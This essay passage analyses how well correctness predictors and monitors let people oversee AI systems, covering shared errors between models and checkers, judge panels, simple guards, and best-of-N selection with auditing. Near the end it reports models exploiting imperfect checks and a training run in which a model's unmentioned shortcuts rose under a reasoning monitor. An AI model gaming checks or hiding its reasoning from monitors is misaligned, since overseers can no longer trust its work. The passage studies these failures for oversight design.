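Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and Johnsen and colleagues suggest that a detector like SafetyCage could help companies comply. Whether it helps depends on how people respond to it, and the research on confidence scores gives reasons for caution.

Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which people did not make better decisions when the scores they saw were accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people tended to do better when the scores were deliberately too high or too low. Cao and colleagues found that seeing scores helped, but calibrating them made no difference. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which improving the AI worsened the combined performance of person and AI.

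One explanation, from Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, is that people have information the program lacks. Suppose that when the program gives its diagnosis of a film a score of 0.8, the diagnosis is right 95% of the time if the doctor feels sure of it and 50% of the time if the doctor has doubts. The score can be perfectly calibrated overall and still mislead the doctor in both cases. On this account, the program's scores should be calibrated separately for each level of the doctor's confidence.

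Another option is to have the radiologist answer without seeing the program's prediction, then combine the two answers by formula. Suppose the program gives pneumonia a 70% probability, and the radiologist is right 90% of the time, whatever the true diagnosis. If the radiologist also says pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 95%. If the radiologist says the lungs are clear, the probability that they are clear is only 79%, and the hospital might want a third opinion. The calculation assumes that the radiologist and the program make their mistakes independently. Nalisnick and colleagues show that combined predictions of this kind don't preserve the person's calibration, partly because a single answer doesn't show how sure the person was.

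People may also check an unflagged answer less carefully than they would have without the monitor. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes, and doctors who check every film with equal care catch 60 of them. After the hospital installs a monitor, they catch 90% of the mistakes it flags but only 10% of the others. If the monitor flags 80 of the mistakes, the doctors catch 74. If it flags 50, about the share that SafetyCage caught on heart disease, they catch 50, fewer than before. With these numbers, the monitor must flag at least 63 of the 100 mistakes for the doctors to catch more than they did without it.

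The 90% and 10% are invented. Finding the real values would require an experiment that compares final decisions with and without the flags, including decisions on unflagged cases. The SPROUT and SafetyCage papers measured how well their detectors find mistakes but did not make this comparison. Stanford Medicine says that EMM increased clinicians' confidence in the program's output in more than half of cases, but more confidence helps only when the program is right.

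### What a correctness score leaves out

A correctness label doesn't show whether the system should have done the task at all. If the X-ray program correctly reports that a patient's lungs are clear, the label is 1 even if the patient never needed an X-ray. The label is also 1 when a language model gives accurate instructions for breaking into a house. A predictor trained on such labels will give both outputs high scores, even if it is made more accurate.

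Detecting harmful outputs takes different labels from predicting correctness, and often a different model. Schirmer and colleagues also tested their monitor on this task, using two collections of conversations. With false alarms limited to 20%, it caught 99.5% of harmful outputs in the collection where its scores came from a model trained on similar conversations, and 32% in the other, where they came from a general-purpose safety model. Even a perfect monitor would evaluate only what the language model wrote, and people would still have to decide whether to use a language model for the job.

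People also have to set the costs in Chow's rule, since the predictor doesn't supply them, and those who set the costs may not be the ones who bear them. The threshold of 0.95 came from setting the cost of a mistake at 100. If the hospital counted only its own expenses and set that cost at 20, it would accept any diagnosis with at least a 75% chance of being right, and patients would bear the rest of the cost.

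## Errors that the predictor shares with the system

A checker can improve a decision only by flagging an output, so it helps only if it flags outputs that are wrong. Suppose the X-ray program misreads 100 of 1,000 films, a second model reads the same films, and the hospital rechecks every film on which the two disagree. The second model also misreads 100. If those are 100 different films, the models disagree on 200, and rechecking these uncovers all of the program's mistakes. If they are the same 100 films, the models never disagree and the hospital finds none of the mistakes, even though the second model is still 90% accurate. A trained correctness predictor also tends to miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

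### How often two models accept the same mistake

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same list of false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of these claims that the models wrongly accept. Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be 1 when a model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, so that the share *S* that both accept is the average of *E*₁*E*₂. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is *S* − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation *ρ* is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). Rearranging gives

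*S* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap there would be if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to error rates of 10% and 5%.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
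| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The overlap can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts no more than that. At 5% overlap the correlation is only 0.69, since a correlation of 1 would require both models to accept exactly the same claims. A correlation that sounds moderate can therefore mean that the weaker model exposes none of the better model's errors.

Two models' errors can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose each model accepts 2% of easy false claims and 38% of hard ones, half the claims are of each kind, and the models err independently within each half. Each model accepts 20% of the claims overall, so if their errors were independent across the whole set, they would both accept the same claim 4% of the time. They actually do so 7.2% of the time, a correlation of 0.20, only because the same claims are hard for both.

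### How alike language models' mistakes are

Multiple-choice exams show whether two models that are both wrong chose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Some agreement above these rates is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But an operator who relies on disagreement between models to detect mistakes will miss a shared one whatever the reason for the match.

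Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on mistakes more often. More accurate models also agreed on mistakes more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

Shared mistakes also distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the answer key. Suppose this model, the judge, is right on 80% of four-choice questions and another model is right on 60%, with both right on 55% and both wrong on 15%. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both miss, the judge marks the other model right on 5% of questions it got wrong and wrong on 5% it got right, so its measured accuracy is still 60%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the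 questions they both miss, the other model's measured accuracy rises to 64%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation for models less accurate than the judge, especially ones from the judge's own company.

Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

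*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

The observed agreement *c*_obs is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities for the options. The expected agreement *c*_exp is the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. A model's accuracy *a* is the average probability it assigns to the right option. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and *k* options, *c*_exp is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1). With two models at 80% and four options, *c*_exp is 0.653. If they actually agree 80% of the time, *κ* is 0.42. A *κ* of 0 means that the models agree no more often than their accuracies imply.

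Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both exams. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. They also had nine models grade free-form answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher against the answer key on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

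With newer models, choosing a predictor from a different company than the system's still reduces shared errors only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation of errors among 15 models that were current in June 2026. On a mixture of exams, the correlation averaged 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families. On a harder exam, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

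The highest correlation between models' errors comes from a study of forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

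The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it seems, because every model's error is calculated from the same outcome. If half of the events happen, two forecasters who pick numbers at random between 0 and 1 will have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Spiro contrasts the models with individual people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if the human figures come from yes-or-no questions scored the same way. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative.

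### Adding more checkers

Polling many models gives limited protection against errors they share. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation *ρ*, their average is about as reliable as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences are logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

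The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on one collection of sentences (71.8% versus 72.0%) and more accurate on two others. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items were from those that people disagreed on most.

A panel can help even when its members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labeling product data, combined 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel beat every one of its members. A vote is most likely to help when the members are about equally good. If one judge is much better than the others, they will sometimes outvote it when it is right. In one of Kohli's collections, the best judge was right 84% of the time and the panel 78%.

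The pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of question. Three models all fail on the first kind, and only one model, a different one each time, fails on each of the other three kinds. Each model is wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if their errors were independent. Yet all three fail on 25% of questions, twice the 12.5% that independence would give.

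Chen tested a larger pool of 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would count as a failure by every model. Still, no vote among the 67 could have produced an accepted answer to those problems. Confidence may not expose such errors either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured confidence by how consistently models repeat an answer, and found that confident mistakes recur across different companies' models more often than expected by chance.

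### Text answers, probes and model families

Two models could reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes, so reading a model's activations instead of its text might avoid shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers compared two measures from each model: its probability of answering "yes" when asked if a claim was true, and the score of a linear probe on its final layer. They measured 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

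Both text answers in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said "yes" too readily. The researchers therefore raised each model's threshold for "yes" until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table splits the remaining overlap into the formula's two terms. The probes used here score a claim by its position between the average activations for true and false claims.

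| | Both accept a false claim | From error rates alone | From correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy. Their errors were about as correlated (0.28) as those of the text answers (0.25). Part of the higher accuracy came from training on labeled claims, which only the probes received.

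Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic regression probes instead, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, so these models, which were weaker, appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, the share with logistic regression probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

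Gorbett and colleagues took all of these claims from fixed datasets. They expect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written. They also turned off the reasoning that some of the models can do before answering, so the results don't show whether reasoning would expose more of the shared mistakes.

### Certifying shared errors without labels

Measuring shared error normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by giving both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one must be true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the evaluator doesn't know which one it is.

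In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. These six contradictions prove that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, compared with an actual rate of 10%. The researchers call this lower bound the consistency floor.

In the other four pairs, the models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". They would give the same verdicts if "larger" were true and both models were right, so an operator who doesn't know the answer can't detect the shared error by any analysis of the verdicts alone. The floor also misses cases in which one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only the false one, because the operator can see that the first model has contradicted itself but can't rule out that the second is right.

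At the adjusted thresholds, the floor certified 30% to 78% of the errors that text answers shared, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% of those that probes shared. On the three harder datasets, when the text answers of a typical pair of models both accepted a claim, it was false 8% to 37% of the time, and the floor certified a rate of 2% to 11%.

A floor of zero therefore does not rule out errors. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently removes its contradictions and lowers the floor to zero, even if the model still accepts false claims. The method also needs pairs in which exactly one claim is true. If a careless rewording makes both true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

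The researchers trained a classifier on both models' activations to pick out false claims among those that both models accepted. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones, and using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's. The best way to find the errors that the two weak judges shared was to use a better judge, since logistic probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on the familiar datasets.

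### Simple checkers and separately written programs

Engineers of safety-critical systems often use a checker that is much simpler than the system and works on different principles. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of an AI system that flies an unmanned aircraft within a permitted region of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position and take over if the aircraft leaves that region. This checker is simple enough for engineers to analyze thoroughly, unlike the AI system.

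A guard of this kind supports a safety argument that doesn't assume the guard and the AI fail independently. Suppose the AI would leave the region on one flight in 10,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard has no faults. A guard without faults catches every departure, and at worst a faulty one misses them all. The chance of an uncaught departure on a flight is then at most 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million, provided that the AI's failure rate doesn't depend on whether the guard is faulty.

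Multiplying the failure rates of two complex systems is much harder to justify. If each fails once in 10,000 uses, independence would imply one joint failure in 100 million uses. Bloomfield and Rushby call this reasoning simplistic, because some situations are hard for every system. Testing can't establish the joint rate either, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli at NASA had already reached the same conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

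Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a simple guard, such as an automatic emergency brake, may brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could drive over, and does nothing about many other hazards. A guard that checks the car's planned maneuvers could do more, but if it relies on the car's own perception, it will also miss any pedestrian the car fails to detect. They suggest putting a second AI system, with its own perception, between the car's main system and the emergency brake. Nobody has to prove that this middle layer is safe, because its only job is to make emergency stops rare.

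A simple guard on the X-ray program could confirm that the image shows a chest and belongs to the right patient. A hospital would still need a second complex reader to confirm that the lungs are clear, because no simple guard can do that.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic experiment on whether separately developed programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

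At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same conceptual mistake. For instance, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot 180. This mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37 of those same tests.

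The same data also show that a second program was valuable. On average, a program failed on about 700 of the million tests, and a pair of programs failed together on about 13. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed about 98% of a typical program's failures. Assuming independence badly overstates this benefit, because it predicts fewer than one shared failure. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied a single small problem and hadn't shown that the technique fails. When some of the technique's proponents attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed the experiment.

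Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply. The 1986 figures for 27 students' programs may not apply to code written by language models, because versions from one model, or from several with correlated errors, could share more faults than the students' versions did.

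### Difference against accuracy

An operator can use the formula to choose between a more accurate checker and one whose errors are less correlated with the model's. Suppose the model accepts 10% of false claims. The first checker accepts 20% of false claims, and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the model's, so the model and the checker both accept 3.2% of false claims. The second accepts 5%, with a correlation of 0.3, so both accept 2.5%. The second checker misses fewer of the model's errors even though its correlation is three times as high. If the first checker's errors were independent of the model's, its joint figure would fall to 2.0%, and it would miss fewer than the second.

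Choosing predictors only for how much they differ can make results worse. On simple facts, the pair of probes with the least correlated errors in Gorbett and colleagues' study both accepted 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker probes, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of their difference. This fits the earlier finding that a stronger model is usually the better judge of another model's answers.

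When candidate checkers are about equally accurate, it matters more how much their errors differ from the model's. If a model and its checker each accept 5% of false claims, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the share of false claims that both accept from 2.2% to 1.2%. Chen found that, at matched quality, a mixed group of models did better than a group whose errors were more correlated.

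Correlation between models' errors matters more as the models improve. It accounted for less than half of the shared errors in Gorbett and colleagues' table, where error rates were high. If two models each accept 1% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same 0.31% of false claims, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. A better checker still leaves fewer errors in total, but assuming independence in this example would understate the shared errors about thirtyfold.

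A model's maker or architecture is a poor guide to how it will behave as a checker on the system's actual mistakes, so the operator has to measure this. The most direct way is to collect outputs known to be wrong and count how many the checker accepts. If it accepts 10 of 50, the estimated share of mistakes it misses is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, finding 50 mistakes means reviewing about 5,000 randomly chosen outputs. Reviewing only the outputs that the checker flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the errors that the checker shares with the system.

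## Selecting outputs by their score, and auditing the predictor

Operators also use correctness predictors to choose between outputs. They can have a language model attempt a question many times and keep an answer that scores well, or use a surrogate model to pick one design out of thousands. Choosing by score favors outputs whose scores are too high, so a predictor that is accurate on average can be much less accurate on the selected outputs.

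### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose a language model gets a question right in 30% of its attempts, and a predictor passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The model retries until an answer passes. Out of 100 attempts, 27 of the 30 right answers pass, and so do 7 of the 70 wrong ones. An answer that passes is therefore right 27 times in 34, or 79% of the time. This holds for every attempt, so more attempts make it more likely that an answer passes but don't make the passing answer more reliable.

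Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a limited number of attempts. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right, and let *τ* and *f* be the shares of right and wrong answers that pass. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). The chance of ending up with a right answer after *N* attempts is

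*S* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and *a*/*s* is the limit of 79%.

| Attempts | At least one attempt is right | At least one attempt passes | The operator gets a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 71% | 57% |
| 10 | 97% | 98% | 78% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 79% |

After ten attempts the model has almost certainly produced at least one right answer, but the operator still gets a wrong one a fifth of the time. Lowering the share of wrong answers that pass from 10% to 1% would raise the limit to 97%. If that share stayed at 10%, a model that was right in half its attempts would raise the limit to 90%. Only a check that never passes a wrong answer, such as a proof checker, removes the limit.

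### Hard questions use up the retries

The limit of 79% assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model is right in 58% of its attempts at the easier half of the questions and 2% at the harder half, which still averages 30%. With one attempt per question, 79% of passing answers are still right. But the easy questions soon get a passing answer, so most of the retries go to the hard ones, where a passing answer is right only 16% of the time. If the model retries until every question has a passing answer, only 54% of those answers are right, even though the predictor and the model's average accuracy across the questions haven't changed.

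In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in code. They had several language models write programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used its standard tests as the predictor. They took the correctness labels from HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests. One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted every number to an integer passed the standard tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set.

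The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong, so the share of wrong programs rose as attempts increased. It rose quickly with some models and slowly with others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

They then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, even though they assigned no penalty to computation. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The same happens in the example with easy and hard questions, where the best number of attempts is three if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the value of a right one.

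Retrying also couldn't always make up for a weak model. Several models' programs were correct less often, even when they passed the standard tests, than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would have let those models match that accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass these tests are more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote them. Using their data, Iyengar found that wrong programs are more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote them, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a model is right 15% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 8% of its passing programs are wrong.

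### More judges and stricter judges

Asking for more verdicts on each answer raises the limit only if it helps right answers more than wrong ones. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to competition mathematics problems. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judged the answer correct. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of right answers that passed from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of wrong answers that passed from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so *a*/*s* fell. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking the majority passed a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to the share of questions that ended with a right answer.

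The best pass mark depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar also studied an AI agent that fixes real software problems, with another model scoring its fixes. When the agent had one attempt, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again when the scorer rejected a good fix. This measure counts a wrong fix the same as no fix, so an operator might still want the filter if wrong fixes do more harm than missing ones. With four or more attempts, the agent solved the most problems with a strict pass mark.

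Iyengar's method uses a small labeled trial to estimate *p*, *τ* and *f* and how much they vary between questions, then uses these estimates to choose the number of attempts and the pass mark. In each setting, at least one version of the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

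### Picking the highest score

Many systems have no pass mark and keep the highest-scoring of *N* candidates, so the result depends on how reliable the predictor's highest scores are. In Iyengar's tests, keeping the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models correctly answered 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for an answer that the judges had passed. On GPQA, the same method was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge.

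The highest score is also likely to be an overestimate. Suppose the bridge engineers use a surrogate to find the deck design that sags least. Suppose also that all the designs actually sag by the same amount, and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The engineers will pick the design whose sag the surrogate underestimates most. On average, it will sag 1.5 cm more than predicted if they compared 10 designs, 2.5 cm more if they compared 100, and 3.2 cm more if they compared 1,000.

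Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, proved a general version of this. If a surrogate's errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected overestimate for the candidate selected from *N* is at most 2*σ*√(ln *N*). In the worst case, the expected overestimate grows in proportion to √(ln *N*), which increases slowly but without limit. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises √(ln *N*) by only 41%.

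A design can be a good choice even if its performance is overestimated. If the true sags are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the average overestimate for the best-looking of 100 designs falls to 0.8 cm. On average, that design sags 7.1 cm less than the mean of all designs, while the true best of the 100 sags 7.5 cm less. The choice is good, but the engineers shouldn't report the predicted sag as the result.

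A correctness predictor that is perfectly calibrated at every score avoids this bias, as long as the candidates are drawn at random from the cases it was calibrated on. But if the predictor picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs, a calibration set of 10,000 includes only about ten that score as high as a typical winner, too few to test calibration at that level. Repeated attempts at one hard question also aren't a random draw from all questions. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) therefore calculates calibration error and the Brier score on the selected answers as well as on all of them.

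### A near-perfect surrogate that picks the worst candidate

Ma and Zhao show with an example that a high *R*² doesn't guarantee a good choice. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. A surrogate predicts every value exactly, except that it predicts 1.1 for one candidate whose value is 0. Its *R*² is 0.995, but it selects that candidate. A surrogate with a very low *R*² can also choose perfectly. If two candidates have values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, *R*² is −161, but the surrogate still ranks the better candidate first. Selection depends only on the ranking, and the surrogate's choice is always within *ε* of the best if and only if the surrogate never ranks a candidate above another that is better by more than *ε*.

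Checking a random sample of predictions doesn't show how often the surrogate's errors change which candidate is selected. Suppose the surrogate badly overestimates 1% of candidates. If those candidates always get the highest scores, one of them will be selected from about 63% of pools of 100, since that is how often a pool contains at least one. If they are all too poor to win even when overestimated, none will ever be selected. A random sample would show an error rate of about 1% in both cases.

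Ma and Zhao, for example, fitted the same kind of linear model twice to the same kind of data. In random samples, the two versions overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates by more than the tolerance. But when each version selected the candidate it scored highest out of 1,000, one never selected a candidate it had overestimated by that much, and the other always did.

### Checking the winners

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to audit the surrogate on its own selections:

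1. Draw a pool of candidates in the same way, and of the same size, as in real use.
2. Let the surrogate pick the winner.
3. Carry out a true evaluation of the winner, such as an experiment or a full simulation, and record whether the surrogate overestimated it by more than the tolerance.
4. Repeat with new pools.

If 300 rounds produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. To guarantee the same for pools of 100 by evaluating randomly sampled candidates, the auditor would have to show that the surrogate overestimates at most one candidate in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 evaluations without finding an overestimate. To audit a language model that keeps the best of 100 answers in the equivalent way, the auditor runs the whole procedure on new questions and grades only the answers it keeps.

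Conformal guarantees have the same weakness when the calibration cases are a random sample. Ma and Zhao used 120 true evaluations to set a minimum that candidates should fall below at most 20% of the time. The guarantee held for random candidates, but candidates selected by their score fell below the minimum as often as 99% of the time. When Ma and Zhao instead set the minimum from an audit of 120 selected candidates, such candidates fell below it at most 15% of the time.

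Ma and Zhao compared ways of judging a surrogate by fitting 432 of them on three tasks. Two tasks involved choosing settings for standard machine-learning methods, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 neural-network designs. They used six kinds of model, three amounts of training data, and four random seeds, and drew the training data either from the whole range of candidates or only from the worse half. Because the true value of every candidate was known, they could calculate exactly how much value was lost by using the surrogate to choose from a pool of 100.

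They ranked the surrogates by this loss and compared the order with the one given by *R*². The rank correlation varied from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the task and training data. They also compared the ranking by loss with the ranking from an audit, which measured how often a newly drawn candidate was clearly better than the winner of a separate pool. That correlation was 0.89 to 0.99. A high correlation is expected with enough rounds, because the audit then comes close to measuring the loss directly. More usefully, the correlation was still 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 rounds of two true evaluations each, and it was higher than for *R*² in all six comparisons.

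This audit statistic is better for comparing surrogates than for measuring how often one fails. Even a surrogate that always picks the best candidate in its pool gets a nonzero score, because a new candidate can be better than everything in the pool.

### Only true evaluations count as evidence

Ma and Zhao argue that when searching for a good design, a surrogate can be used freely to choose what to try next, but conclusions about which candidate is best, or how good it is, must rest on true evaluations. They proved that under this rule the conclusions hold with the chosen confidence no matter how bad the surrogate is, so a bad surrogate only wastes evaluations.

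Without the rule, a search can become more confident in a wrong answer. Ma and Zhao constructed a case with two candidates in which the search counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements. Because the predictions agree with one another, the search reaches full confidence in the wrong candidate without evaluating either one. In a less extreme experiment, they searched for the best settings with a surrogate trained only on the worse half of the options. When they relied on its predictions without checking them, it gave a value of 0.43 for a choice whose true value was 0.34.

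Even under this rule, a surrogate can greatly reduce the number of true evaluations. To find neural-network designs in the top 1%, Ma and Zhao had an audited surrogate pick the best of 100 candidates and evaluated only that one. This took 25 times fewer true evaluations per design than drawing candidates at random, or 14 times fewer over 100 designs after counting the training data and the audit. A smarter search than random drawing, still without a surrogate, would have narrowed the gap.

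They also cite a real case from materials science. Researchers used machine learning to screen millions of possible crystals, and the team running an automated laboratory guided by the rankings reported making dozens of new compounds. Other scientists re-examined the evidence and concluded that most were misidentified or already known.

### Training the base system on the score

Selection has a larger effect when developers use the score to train the base system. Suppose they take the language model that is right 30% of the time and train it on the answers that passed. If it learns to give those answers in the same proportions, it will be right 79% of the time. But if the predictor always gives the same answer the same score, it will now pass everything the model writes, including the 21% that is wrong, so it can't detect any of the model's remaining mistakes.

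More training with the same predictor can make matters worse, because the model may start producing wrong answers that score even higher than right ones. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on an imperfect check may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses instead of solving the task. They also expect mislabeled examples to limit how much weaker models gain from such training, although they didn't test this.

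The same problem can affect a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning influenced its reward. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Developers who train a model on a predictor's score therefore need another way to measure the result. They can hold back a second predictor for evaluation, though it won't reveal errors that both predictors miss, or they can label a random sample of the new model's outputs.

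### Correcting an accuracy estimate with a few labels

A random sample of labels can also be combined with the predictor's scores. The average score estimates the system's overall accuracy without any new labels, but it is wrong if the scores are too high or too low. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few labels to measure that bias and remove it. With *N* scored outputs, *n* of them labeled, the estimate is

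accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*x*ᵢ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*z*ⱼ − *c*(*x*ⱼ)),

where the first sum covers all the outputs and the second covers the labeled ones.

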